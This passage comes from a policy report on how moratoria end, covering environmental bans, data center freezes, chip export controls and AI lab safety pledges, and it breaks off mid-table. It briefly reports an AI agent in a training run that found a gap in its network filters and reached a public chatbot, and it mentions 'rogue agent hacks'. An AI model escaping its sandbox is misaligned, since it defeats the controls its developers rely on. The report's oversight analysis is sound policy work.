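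In August 2026 Brazil's Supreme Court ruled that both the pact and the state laws against it were constitutional (Sá Pessoa, *Brazil Supreme Court upholds laws that led to downfall of Amazon soy*, 2026). It also ended the antitrust case (O Tempo, *STF extingue todos os processos sobre Moratória da Soja na Justiça*, 2026). By then the traders had left the pact seven months earlier, and Abiove spoke of the moratorium in the past tense.

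Of the four reversals, this one has the strongest evidence that lobbying was the cause. Named groups sought specific measures against the pact, and the companies left it when the tax measure took effect. No price shock or change of national government explains the reversal instead.

Rausch and colleagues expect the pact's end to cause about 1.4 million hectares of extra deforestation over ten years, plus or minus 0.67 million. There is no sign of it so far. Deforestation in the Brazilian Amazon was 38% lower in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier (Mongabay, *Amazon deforestation falls to 10-year low in first half of 2026*, 2026). Half a year is too short to test a ten-year forecast, but the fall suggests that a determined government can matter more than a private pact.

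A voluntary agreement among AI labs could fail in the same way. Antitrust agencies look for competitors that agree to hold back and share data to prove it. Many US states give data centers tax breaks, and a legislature could deny them to any company that joined. The labs would need an antitrust exemption before they began, and probably a federal law to stop states from punishing members.

### Two bans that have lasted

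In 1988 governments adopted a treaty to regulate mining in Antarctica, but Australia and France refused to ratify it. In 1991 governments agreed to ban mining instead, as part of the Madrid Protocol. The ban took effect in 1998 and allows only scientific research on minerals. It has no expiry date, although many people think it ends in 2048. Until 2048, changing it takes the agreement of every country with a vote on Antarctic matters. After that, any of them may call a conference to review it, but an amendment needs ratification by three-quarters of those countries, including all 26 that had a vote in 1991. The ban would also stay in place until binding rules for mining were in force. If an approved amendment did not take effect, a country could eventually withdraw from the protocol.

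These protections are strong, but nobody has tested them. No company has found a deposit in Antarctica that it could mine at a profit, so the ban may not yet be binding in the sense used here. Countries could replace a mining treaty with a ban because no company had a mine to lose. Likewise, a limit on AI would be easiest to agree on while it was still beyond what developers could build, though any time left to do this is quickly running out.

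Opposition has eroded the whaling moratorium, since hunting continued while the commercial catch limit formally stayed at zero. The International Whaling Commission voted in 1982 to set that limit from the 1985–86 season, and lifting it takes three-quarters of the votes. Members that objected in time were exempt, including Norway, which resumed commercial whaling in 1993. Japan withdrew its objection after the United States threatened its fishing rights in American waters. It then killed hundreds of whales in most years under an exception for research, until the International Court of Justice ruled in 2014 that its main Antarctic program did not qualify.

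The commission had promised to reconsider the moratorium by 1990. Its scientists developed a method for setting safe catch limits, but members never agreed on the accompanying inspection rules, and the chair of the scientific committee resigned in protest in 1993. Many members had come to oppose whaling on principle, whatever the state of the whale populations. Supporters of a compute pause could likewise be tempted to change the conditions for lifting it, and a country that had agreed to a temporary limit would have reason to feel cheated.

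Japan proposed a return to commercial whaling at the International Whaling Commission in 2018, lost the vote 41 to 27, and left the commission the next year. It now hunts commercially in its own waters but has stopped whaling in the Antarctic. The moratorium survived because one country's whaling takes little away from the others, but if a country left an AI pause, the rest would have to worry about what it was building.

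### What set the survivors apart

**Commercial value.** Antarctic minerals have no commercial value at present, and the market for whale meat was already shrinking when the moratorium began. Japan consumed more than 200,000 tonnes a year in the early 1960s, but only a few thousand by the time it left the commission. The United States and England ended their limits when oil and gas prices reached record levels. The soy pact shows that total value isn't the only factor. It apparently cost farmers little, but its opponents controlled a state legislature and found an easy way to pressure a few dozen companies.

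**Number of parties.** Having many parties helps a limit last only if they must agree to end it. Antarctica's ban and the whaling moratorium continue unless a very large majority agrees to end them. The US riders expired unless both houses of Congress renewed them every year. One minister could lift England's moratorium, and each soy trader could leave its pact at any time. A trader that stayed would have paid more tax than rivals that left, so the first departures put pressure on the rest.

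**Verification.** In these six cases, monitoring affected how well a limit worked more than how long it lasted. The soy moratorium did not survive, even though satellites checked individual farms, auditors reviewed the traders' suppliers each year, and compliance was high. The whaling moratorium outlasted Japan's "research" catches, which were openly known. A compute pause may be different, because hidden training runs are harder to detect than cleared forest, and suspicion alone could end an agreement.

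The American threat to Japan's fishing rights worked because it was specific and came from a country able to carry it out. Vaguer threats did little. New Zealand's government reversed its exploration ban even though its foreign ministry advised that doing so would probably be inconsistent with several free-trade agreements. In Brazil, Rausch and colleagues note that the US trade office cited Mato Grosso's law in a June 2026 decision that supports a 25% tariff, but the traders had already left the moratorium in January. To deter an early end to a compute pause, trading partners would have to state the penalty in advance.

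A compute pause resembles the US offshore drilling ban in 2008 more than the Antarctic mining ban, because expanding compute is already very valuable and the owners of that compute are well organized.

### Why famous reversals can mislead

Moratoria that are reversed usually get more news coverage than those that last. Suppose that out of 100 moratoria, 20 are reversed and 80 last. If half of the reversals become well known but only 5% of the survivors do, people will hear about 10 reversals and 4 survivors. They will conclude that 71% of moratoria fail, when the true figure is 20%. The six cases here have the same bias, since four were included because they ended early.

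A moratorium's survival can also overstate its durability. Oil was fairly cheap for most of the period from 1986 to 2003, and few companies were desperate to drill in new waters. The US riders lasted 26 years, but they faced serious pressure only in the last few. Anyone who cites a long-lived moratorium as a model for AI should first count the years in which breaking it would have been very profitable.

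Nobody appears to have compiled a full list of environmental moratoria and measured how long they lasted. The nearest equivalent concerns protected areas, such as national parks. In 2019 Rachel Golden Kroner and colleagues counted 3,749 cases since 1892 of governments weakening, shrinking or abolishing one. They linked 62% of these to industrial-scale extraction or development. The world has more than 200,000 protected areas, so even if each case involved a different one, under 2% were affected. The real share is probably higher, because records are incomplete. But governments tend to put parks on remote land that few businesses want, so we can infer little from the low figure about limits on something profitable.

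Research on government programs suggests that elections matter too. Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell followed US federal programs created between 1971 and 2003 and found that changes in the partisan makeup of Congress strongly affected which ones survived. New Zealand's ban fits this pattern, but spending programs, unlike most moratoria, have beneficiaries who notice when the money stops.

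Because these cases are few and were chosen partly for their outcomes, we can't use them to estimate how likely a compute pause is to last. They are more useful as a list of ways a pause could end.

| Moratorium | Legal form | Lifespan | Trigger | Kind of ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US offshore drilling | Annual budget riders, with a presidential ban from 1990 | 26 years, to September 2008 | Record oil prices in an election year | Lapse |
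| New Zealand offshore exploration | Statute | Nearly 7 years, to August 2025 | Change of government, then a gas shortage | Reversal by repeal |
| English fracking | Ministerial policy | Nearly 3 years, to September 2022 | New prime minister and record gas prices | Reversal, undone after 35 days |
| Amazon soy | Voluntary pact among traders | About 19 years, to January 2026 | State tax law and antitrust case | Reversal by mass withdrawal |
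| Antarctic mining | Treaty | Since 1998 | None so far | Still in force, but untested |
| Commercial whaling | Decision by a treaty body | Since the 1985–86 season | Defeat of Japan's 2018 proposal led to its exit | Still in force, with some erosion |

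## What happened to limits on data centers and chips

Governments have already limited data centers and advanced chips, the main physical inputs to AI training, but seldom to make AI safer. Most data center pauses are about electricity bills, water and noise, while the United States restricts chip exports mainly to hold back China's military. These cases therefore can't show whether voters would defend a limit adopted for AI safety. They are better evidence of how a limit holds up under commercial pressure, because a compute pause would restrict many of the same companies.

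### Texas freezes permits before an election

In November 2025 Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, appeared with Google executives and called the state the "epicenter of AI development". By the next summer, rural communities were fighting data center projects that they feared would strain the grid and use up local water. On 3 August 2026, three months before he stood for re-election, Abbott ordered an audit of every data center waiting to join the Texas grid and halted new connections until the audit was finished. *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (Office of the Texas Governor, 2026) put requests to join the grid at 474 gigawatts (GW), more than five times the state's record peak demand. Data centers accounted for about 90% of the new requests.

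Developers could avoid this order by building their own gas plants and staying off the grid. On 21 September Abbott closed that loophole by telling the state's environmental regulator, the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality, not to issue any permits for data center projects. According to The Gilmer Mirror's *Gov. Greg Abbott broadens moratorium on data center approvals* (2026), the freeze was to last until the grid operator, ERCOT, and the state's water planning board finished their audits.

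Texas kept permitting data centers after the freeze began. Two campaign groups, Public Citizen and FracTracker Alliance, found 35 permitting actions in the following weeks (Baddour, 2026, *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Abbott’s Pause, Report Finds*). The regulator replied that it was complying (Foxhall, 2026, *Watchdog group criticizes TCEQ for advancing data center permits*), but its automated filing system had kept clearing construction permits. The regulator suspended 17 approvals and took the system offline so that staff could check whether each application was for a data center (Gault, 2026, *Portal Texas Used to ‘Rubber Stamp’ Data Centers Down*). Reviews of air emissions still appeared to continue as before (Larned, 2026, *TCEQ suspends stormwater approvals, other data center-related reviews appear unchanged*).

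Some of this was probably due to administrative confusion. Inside Climate News had reported in early September that Texas did not have a complete mailing list of its data center operators. A compute pause could similarly miss some operators if officials adopted it before they had a register of large clusters and the companies that run them.

Abbott lost to the Democrat Gina Hinojosa on 3 November. Ten days later his office told the regulator that ERCOT had finished gathering information on how data centers affect nearby communities. *Greg Abbott lifts Texas data center pause after Gina Hinojosa win* (Mesa, 2026) reports that the regulator was issuing permits again by 16 November, eight weeks after the freeze began. According to *Texas Lifts Short-Lived Data Center Moratorium Despite Clear Public Opposition* (Hawking, 2026), the Financial Times described the message from Abbott's office as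 a directive. Public Citizen complained in *Lame-Duck Data Center Rush* (2026) that the regulator had restarted without telling the public.

### Why the freeze ended when it did

The official explanation is that the review had served its purpose. This has some merit, because ERCOT had told regulators on 5 November that 433 of 465 projects had responded, enough for a meaningful analysis. Abbott's September letter also stated the condition loosely in one place, saying agencies must wait "until this information is acquired", which had arguably happened.

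Elsewhere in the same letter, however, he told the regulator to wait until ERCOT "completes its review". The Gilmer Mirror's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* (2026) notes that ERCOT had gathered information on only one of several issues Abbott had asked about, and would not report its findings until 10 December. *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor's data center audit by December* (Walton, 2026) reports that ERCOT had been aiming for that month since the summer. Abbott had justified the freeze by saying that the regulator needed to consider the audit when judging applications. The regulator could not do so before ERCOT delivered its findings, and waiting for them would have taken only four more weeks.

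Lobbying is a plausible reason for the notice of 13 November, but no published document or report ties a particular company to it. Developers wanted the permits, and they had just won easier terms from the state's utility commission. *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection* (DiGangi, 2026), published on the day the permit freeze began, reported that the commission had dropped a non-refundable connection fee and extended some deadlines.

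The election is the explanation that best fits the timing. Abbott imposed the freeze six weeks before the vote and lifted it ten days after. Hinojosa's campaign website had called it "a scam" that Abbott would probably lift on 4 November, nine days before he did. His defeat may also have given him a reason to hurry, since Hinojosa had promised to keep approvals paused until the legislature passed new protections. As an outgoing governor, Abbott faced no later election in which voters could punish him for breaking his word, much like the policymaker in the last period of Barro and Gordon's model. Nobody can know whether he would have waited for the audit if he had won.

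This was a reversal by the definitions used here. Supporters of a compute pause could learn from Abbott's letter to word each condition only one way, because an official given two wordings can choose the easier one. A single condition, such as "until the auditors publish their final report," would have been harder to get around.

### The rush before the next governor

Abbott remains governor until 19 January 2027, and developers have a strong incentive to get their permits before then. Michael Thomas, whose company Cleanview tracks energy projects, found that Texas approved no new permits for data center gas plants for almost two months, then approved 2.9 GW in a few days. In *Texas Just Started Approving Data Center Permits Again*, Thomas (2026) counts 38 more permits pending and expects the state to approve another 6 to 10 GW before Hinojosa takes office. That would add between a quarter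 and two-fifths to the 24 GW that Texas had approved by mid-November.

Most of those 24 GW exist only on paper, with about 3 GW operating or under construction. For many developers, then, the freeze was not yet binding. A few had much more at stake:

- SpaceX received a permit for 35 gas turbines at its planned $24 billion site near Brownsville. Satellite images show that it had begun installing them beforehand.
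- A campus for OpenAI has permits for less than half the power it needs, but its developer is constructing all ten buildings at once.
- A campus for Anthropic is meant to run on 1.6 GW from its own gas plant and has a permit for about 490 megawatts (MW). A $15 billion loan is helping to pay for it.

These companies kept building as if they would get the missing permits. Their half-finished buildings then made a long freeze more expensive for them and their lenders, as stockpiled chips did in the earlier example. A government that wants a pause to hold should therefore both halt construction and withhold final approval.

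Hinojosa can issue a directive of her own on her first day, but it probably wouldn't cancel permits already granted. The legislature meets from 12 January, and most laws it passes in the spring wouldn't take effect until September. Analysts at TD Cowen, an investment firm, think the rush of permits will make Democrats demand that she be tougher. In that case the companies would gain a few gigawatts now but face stricter rules later.

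Repealing tax breaks for data centers may outlast any freeze. Since 2015 Texas has offered large data centers a sales tax exemption lasting up to 20 years. Mesa reports that 23 state senators, including the Republican who chairs the finance committee, support repealing it. Repeal wouldn't stop anyone from building, but developers would need a new law to get the exemption back.

The audit itself continues. ERCOT wants to publish each project's water use, electricity demand and noise levels, but only six of more than 400 projects have agreed, according to *ERCOT wants data centers to publicly disclose project details* (Foxhall, 2026).

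### A county backs down and a state sets a time limit

In May 2026, Hill County, south of Dallas, adopted a data center moratorium of up to a year, apparently the first by a Texas county. A developer with contracts to buy more than 800 acres sued on 27 May for $100 million, arguing that the county had exceeded its powers. Eight days later the commissioners voted unanimously to replace the moratorium with a checklist of requirements for developers.

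The developer had a fairly strong case, because Texas counties usually have no power to block development. But the county rescinded the moratorium before any court ruled. For a rural government, even a small chance of paying $100 million can outweigh the benefits of waiting a year. *Texas county rescinds data center moratorium after lawsuit* (Goldenstein, 2026) reports that the county's top official still considered the moratorium a success, since some less desirable projects had left and officials had gained time to write the checklist. That is fair, although the county had planned on much more time. A state that wants its counties to keep their moratoriums when sued could give them clear authority to impose them and agree to pay their legal costs.

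New York's pause is more secure. Governor Kathy Hochul, a Democrat, signed an executive order on 14 July 2026 that halts new "hyperscale" data centers, the largest kind, for one year but does not cover smaller ones. *‘I wouldn't call it panic’* (Long and Webb, 2026) calls it the first state-level pause on data center construction. It quotes a lobbyist who said the industry's real worry was "the precedent", because developers must now assume that any state could do the same.

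The order will lapse in July 2027 unless Governor Hochul extends it, and she could cancel it sooner. New York's legislators have passed a bill that would regulate data centers more strictly, and it was on its way to her at the start of December, according to *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far* (Dalban, 2026). If she signs it, some restrictions will outlast her order, and the moratorium will have served as a stopgap while lawmakers wrote permanent rules, which is the usual purpose of such pauses.

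Most other states have not adopted a moratorium. Maine's legislature voted for one in April, but the governor didn't sign it. By September lawmakers in at least 15 states had proposed one, and Heatmap's *These 5 States Are Primed for a Data Center Pause* (2026) named New Hampshire as the most likely to adopt one next. The state has almost no data centers, and opponents had already defeated the only two New Hampshire projects in Heatmap's database. A pause there would be easy to adopt and keep because, like Antarctica's mining ban, it would restrict an industry with little or no local presence.

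### Local moratoria and the federal government

Cities and counties have moved much faster than states. By August 2026, most states had at least one local government that had acted to pause data center construction (Aton, 2026, *Coming to a county near you*). The number has probably grown since then, because in November voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centers and sided against development in 40.

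Nobody appears to have published a count of how many local moratoria officials later extended, made permanent or dropped. Aton reports that most of these measures are pauses while officials write standards, so many should end on schedule. A simple count would not distinguish a county that lifts its moratorium as planned, after adopting noise limits, from Hill County, which ended its moratorium under pressure from a lawsuit.

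To defeat local pauses, the industry must lobby hundreds of councils, whereas a single governor could restart permits across Texas. But a developer can move to the next county, so local moratoria may last while doing little to limit the total supply of compute.

The federal government could try to override state limits on data centers. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a provision from a budget bill that would have discouraged states from regulating AI for years. President Trump revived the idea that December with an executive order creating a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also called for a federal law to override many of those laws, but said the proposal should not override state laws on data center infrastructure, apart from general permitting reforms. This exception suggests that the White House saw data center siting as a local matter, or at least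 wanted to avoid a fight over it.

The administration has worked around local opposition in other ways. Another order, from July 2025, sped up federal permits for data centers and offered federal land for them. In March 2026, technology companies signed a voluntary pledge at the White House to buy, bring or build their own power supply so that households wouldn't face higher bills. If companies keep that promise, they will remove one of the main reasons for local pauses, but they won't address concerns about AI safety.

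Some members of Congress want a nationwide pause on data center construction instead of an override. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill for one in 2026. Long and Webb report that Frank Pallone, the top Democrat on the House energy committee, later supported the bill, but congressional Democrats as a whole did not. Sanders is unusual in mentioning "existential threats" alongside jobs and privacy as a reason to slow down.

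### Amsterdam, Singapore and Dublin

Three older pauses have already ended, so it is possible to see what followed.

| Pause | What officials stopped | What replaced it | Building afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam area, 2019–2020 | New data centers in Amsterdam and neighboring Haarlemmermeer | Designated zones, efficiency standards and a limit on growth to 2030 | Resumed within the limit, until the city closed its doors again in 2025 |
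| Singapore, 2019–2022 | New data centers, by withholding land and approvals | A competition for small amounts of new capacity | About 80 MW approved in 2023, and a plan in 2024 for at least 300 MW more |
| Dublin area, 2021–2025 | Most new grid connections | A duty to provide generation or storage, and to match most demand with new renewable power | Too early to tell |

None of these places had a sudden boom after lifting a pause. Amsterdam allowed about 670 MW of growth over roughly ten years. Singapore already had around 1,400 MW of data centers, so its first round of approvals, four years after the pause began, added less than 6%. Both cities replaced the halt with a cap, so there was no day when everyone could start building. Texas, by contrast, lifted its freeze with nothing in its place and got a rush. This fits the earlier point from AI Impacts about limits that end suddenly. A shortage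 of land or grid capacity also held back building in the three older cases, and nothing similar would slow AI training once a pause ended.

The comparison looks less favorable when it includes data centers built outside the restricted area. While Singapore paused new data centers, developers built across the border in the Malaysian state of Johor, which went from about 10 MW of data centers in 2021 to hundreds of megawatts within a few years. The pause achieved its purpose of saving Singapore's electricity, but a pause on AI compute would have failed if training runs had moved to a neighboring country.

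Ireland's data centers kept growing for years after the country limited new grid connections. Its regulator tightened the rules for new connections in November 2021, and the grid operator then signaled that Dublin would have no room for more data centers until about 2028. Data centers' share of the country's metered electricity still rose from 14% in 2021 to 22% in 2024, according to Ireland's statistics office, because companies with existing contracts were still filling their sites. Some developers also asked for gas connections to generate their own power, as others later did in Texas. A halt on new data centers would take years to slow the growth of AI compute if it exempted every project that already had a contract.

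All three governments said they wanted time to plan, and all three eventually produced a plan. The pauses mostly succeeded in the sense used here, but they had some advantages that a compute pause would lack. Officials could measure spare grid capacity, so they knew roughly when to loosen the limits. Data centers also competed with homes and other businesses for electricity, which gave the pauses natural supporters.

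### Chip limits that companies designed around

Export controls come closer to a cap on compute, since they limit how many advanced chips a country can buy. They don't necessarily reduce the world's total supply of chips, because manufacturers can sell the same chips to other buyers. Chip makers have still fought these controls hard, and a limit on global production would cost them far more.

US limits on AI chip sales to China have eroded, in the sense used here. The United States first barred sales of the most advanced chips in October 2022. Nvidia, the leading supplier, soon offered two slower versions, the A800 and H800, that stayed just inside the limits. The government didn't tighten the rules to cover them until October 2023, and in the meantime Chinese companies bought large numbers of them. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on about 2,000 H800s. After the rules were tightened, Nvidia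 designed another chip for China, the H20.

| Limit | What it did | How long it lasted | Who loosened it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Diffusion Rule | Capped chip sales to most countries | January to May 2025, without ever binding buyers | A new administration |
| H20 license requirement | Stopped sales of the H20 to China | April to July 2025 | The administration that had imposed it |
| Ban on selling the H200 to China | Kept a much stronger chip out of China | From the chip's launch in 2023 to December 2025 | The same administration |

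The Biden administration issued the **AI Diffusion Rule** on 13 January 2025, a week before it left office. Close allies could buy advanced chips freely, while China and other countries under arms embargoes remained shut out. Most other countries faced a cap of roughly 50,000 chips each through 2027, with extra allowances for approved companies and small orders. At the chip speed assumed earlier, 50,000 chips could complete a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in 58 days and one the size of Grok 4's in about nine and a half months. The cap would therefore have left most countries able to attempt one frontier project, but not to build several.

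Companies would not have to comply with the rule until 15 May, which gave opponents four months to fight it. Nvidia called it "misguided", an Oracle executive described it as destructive to the American technology industry, and Microsoft asked the new administration to remove the caps on friendly countries. Anthropic argued for keeping and strengthening the controls. On 13 May the Commerce Department announced it would rescind the rule and not enforce it, saying the rule would have stifled innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries. Trump was visiting the Gulf that week, and Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates were negotiating large purchases of chips.

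The new administration might have dropped the rule without any lobbying, since it had already revoked Biden's executive order on AI. The delay still helped the rule's opponents, because no company had yet adapted to it and nobody stood to lose from its repeal. A long lead time before a compute cap takes effect would help the cap's opponents in the same way.

The Trump administration both imposed and reversed the restriction on selling Nvidia's H20 chip to China, so a change of government can't explain the reversal. In April 2025 the administration told Nvidia that it would need a license for those sales, and the company wrote off $4.5 billion in inventory and purchase commitments. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued in public and in private that the restriction would hand the Chinese market to Huawei. He met Trump in July, and within days Nvidia announced that the government had promised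 to grant the licenses.

The chip's capabilities had not changed, so lobbying probably explains much of the decision, but trade talks also mattered. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the decision to a deal over Chinese rare-earth magnets. A country can always trade away a limit it imposes on another, which is a reason to keep a compute pause out of wider negotiations.

H20 sales barely recovered afterwards because Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the chip. Lifting a limit does not restore the earlier market if the buying country's government has decided to do without the product.

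In December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its **H200** chip to approved Chinese customers. The H200 has six to seven times the processing power of the H20, by the measure used in US export rules. In January 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule that replaced near-automatic refusal with case-by-case review. The rule also capped each product's shipments to China at half the volume sold in the United States, so if US sales double, the amount China may buy doubles too.

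The Senate had added a measure to the annual defense bill that would have made chip makers serve American buyers before Chinese ones. Nvidia opposed it, Huang visited lawmakers in early December, and Congress left it out of the final bill. Some officials sincerely shared the company's view that Chinese developers should depend on American chips, so it is hard to tell how much Nvidia's access mattered and how much its arguments did. But the industry's role is much better documented than in Texas, with public statements and known meetings shortly before each decision.

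The government also gained a financial interest in sales. In August 2025 Nvidia agreed to give it 15% of the revenue from H20 sales to China, and Trump later announced that it would take 25% of H200 sales there. The earlier warning about charging fees to approve training runs applies more strongly when the fee is a quarter of the price. A legislature that wants a compute cap to last could forbid such payments, or at least require that the government earn the same amount whether it approves or refuses a request.

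## Holding a pause while rivals continue

The strongest argument for lifting a pause is that rivals have not paused, and Jensen Huang made a mild form of it when he warned that Huawei would take any market Nvidia gave up. Most objections to a pause are about its drawbacks, which lawmakers could foresee when they adopted it. A rival's progress also takes away the benefit, because halting one company or country does little for safety if another soon builds the same system.

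### A payoff table for two rivals

Suppose two countries, A and B, each decide whether to hold to a pause or keep training. The payoffs below are invented. Higher is better, and A's is listed first.

| | B holds | B trains |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds** | 8, 8 | 0, 10 |
| **A trains** | 10, 0 | 3, 3 |

If B holds, A gets 10 by training and 8 by holding. If B trains, A gets 3 by training and 0 by holding. A therefore does better by training in either case, and so does B. Both end up training and get 3 each, when they could have had 8 each if both had held.

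Verification changes this if each country responds to what it sees. Suppose inspectors have a chance d of catching a secret training run early, and the other country then resumes too, which leaves both with 3. A country that cheats can expect

3d + 10(1 − d) = 10 − 7d

That is less than 8 if d is above 29%, so fairly weak inspections would be enough. But if being the only country with the most advanced AI were worth 30 instead of 10, inspectors would have to catch cheating more than 81% of the time.

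Beliefs about the danger matter as much as inspections. If rushing is dangerous even for the winner, as in Carlsmith's example, the payoff for training while the other country pauses might be only 7. Neither country would then want to break the pause while the other kept it, and inspectors would only need to reassure each country that the other was still pausing.

More rivals make a pause harder to keep. If five companies each have an independent 90% chance of keeping it for a year, the chance that all five do is 59%.

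### What Anthropic promised, and what it changed

No inspectors check whether AI companies keep their pledges to pause, and competition has already changed the best-known pledge. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of safety rules, Anthropic (2023) promised to pause scaling whenever its models became too capable for its existing safety measures. Scaling meant any broad increase in capability, whether from more compute or better algorithms. The company also promised to test for dangerous abilities at every fourfold increase in effective compute, and to manage its finances so that it could afford to pause.

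This promise depended little on what rivals did. Anthropic wrote that a catastrophic risk from other companies' language models would not make the same risk acceptable in its own. It allowed one exception, for an extreme emergency in which a clearly bad actor, such as a rogue state, was scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. Even then, it would consult governments first and make its case publicly as far as possible. The policy's weakness was that Anthropic's board could rewrite it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors.

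Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The company dropped this pledge in February 2026, in an update that *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, calls the policy's most significant yet. An executive explained that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" while "competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

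In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons:

- Tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which made it hard to persuade anyone else to act.
- The political climate had turned against regulation.
- One company could not meet the strictest requirements alone. For example, the research organization RAND judged that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

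Under the earlier test, a change is based on evidence if knowing the same facts at the outset would have prevented the pledge. The first and third reasons probably pass, at least in part. Anthropic had also hoped that governments would be cooperating by this stage, and they were not. But it knew in 2023 that it had competitors, and it had written the policy so that their conduct would not be an excuse.

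The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. An appendix introduced in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) makes Anthropic's promises to delay depend on competitors. The first three rows below summarize the appendix as it stands in *Version 3.4* (2026), and the last is inferred from what the appendix omits.

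| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and clearly no competitor will soon have one | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until its lead is gone |
| Every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures | To delay until it matches them |
| A competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could afford | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
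| Competitors are close behind and some have weak safeguards | Nothing specific, though it would "strongly consider" pausing |

A highly capable model is roughly one that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers, or double the pace of AI progress. The situation in the last row is probably the most likely. Amodei has written that leading US companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The promise is therefore weakest when the pressure to continue is greatest.

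Anthropic's rewrite of the policy has some merits. Barro and Gordon's model suggests that a modest promise can be credible where an ambitious one is not. Anthropic also made the change openly, before it reached the levels where a long pause was most likely, and promised regular public reports on its models' risks, some with outside review. But Anthropic itself judges which situation it is in, and its yearly outside audit covers whether it followed its procedures, not whether its decisions were right.

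### Four company pauses in 2026

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allowed the company to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the chance of severe harm. This was a lower bar than Anthropic's 2023 exception, which required an imminent global catastrophe. By August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting the framework, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI's new monitoring added about 20% in compute overhead, which less careful competitors could avoid.

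Both companies nevertheless paused some work that year, although no policy or agreement clearly forced them to.

| Pause | What the company wanted to do first | Length |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Strengthen monitoring, alignment and security | Two weeks |
| Anthropic, summer | Respond to two incidents involving its models | Several weeks |
| OpenAI, September | Confirm that it had closed a network gap, and test the system further | 11 days |
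| Anthropic, from November | Secure its model weights and improve alignment work | At least six weeks, to January |

Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reports that OpenAI paused frontier training in August and moved resources into safety. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites the breach of Hugging Face and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might be critically dangerous at hacking. Two weeks later Anthropic disclosed its own pause. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, describes the two companies as competing to look more careful while trying not to lose customers to each other. Such competition can start a short pause, but it gives neither company a reason to stay paused after the other resumes.

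OpenAI's September pause had the clearest condition for ending. On 20 September an AI agent in a training run found a gap in the company's network filters and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then halted training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had "validated that the gap is resolved" and run more attack tests, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that OpenAI resumed on 1 October with new offline training environments. The pause seems to have ended as planned, though OpenAI itself decided that it had met the condition.

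Anthropic's delay is the only one of the four not prompted by an incident, and Amodei has said it could last longer if necessary. He called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race, although according to the forecast described earlier it would delay dangerous capabilities by only a few days. Starting the run in January without better security would defeat the delay's stated purpose, but outsiders would have difficulty proving that this had happened.

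Both companies asked METR, an independent evaluation group, to review their summer incidents. A review of what went wrong is different from a right to keep training stopped. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, observe that at most labs an outsider can ask, warn or publish, but cannot stop anything. They want each company to answer in public who inside it can stop a project, who outside it checks the decision, and what happens when AI builds AI faster than people can check it. An acceptable answer must contain:

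- a named person who owns the decision;
- the date the arrangement took effect;
- a number that somebody else can measure, such as how many decisions changed after a challenge;
- a stop that the company has used or tested under independent observation, or an admission that it has not.

OpenAI's September pause had a date and a real stop, but the company attributed the decision only to "we" and checked its own repair.

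Rosenbacke and colleagues ask companies to begin by publishing these answers, which a lab could do alone within a week. They also want companies to publish how long they take to build a system and to check it. Contracts would later give an outsider the power to stop work, and laws would make the arrangement last. They accept that publication alone slows nobody, but a company loses little by publishing first, whereas the first company to pause may lose customers. The financial pressure is large. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic signed compute agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, many of them running for years.

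### What the White House accord requires

On 29 September 2026, during OpenAI's second pause, its president, Greg Brockman, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed too, along with President Trump. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the four layers of control that it calls for:

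1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, and that keep them from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The accord sets no ceiling on compute or capability, gives no auditor the power to halt a training run, and creates no regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and told companies to police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the problem as largely solved. The companies did agree to meet regularly to write safety standards, and the text leaves open the possibility of turning the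 measures into law.

The third layer could still help a later pause. An auditor who already knows a company's systems could confirm within days that a training run had stopped, while a new inspectorate might need months to learn them.

### Three arms limits between rival states

Governments have more experience than companies of holding back when a rival might not. The three limits below all ended, so they are better evidence of how such agreements fail than of how often they do.

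| Limit | What it restricted | How parties checked | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
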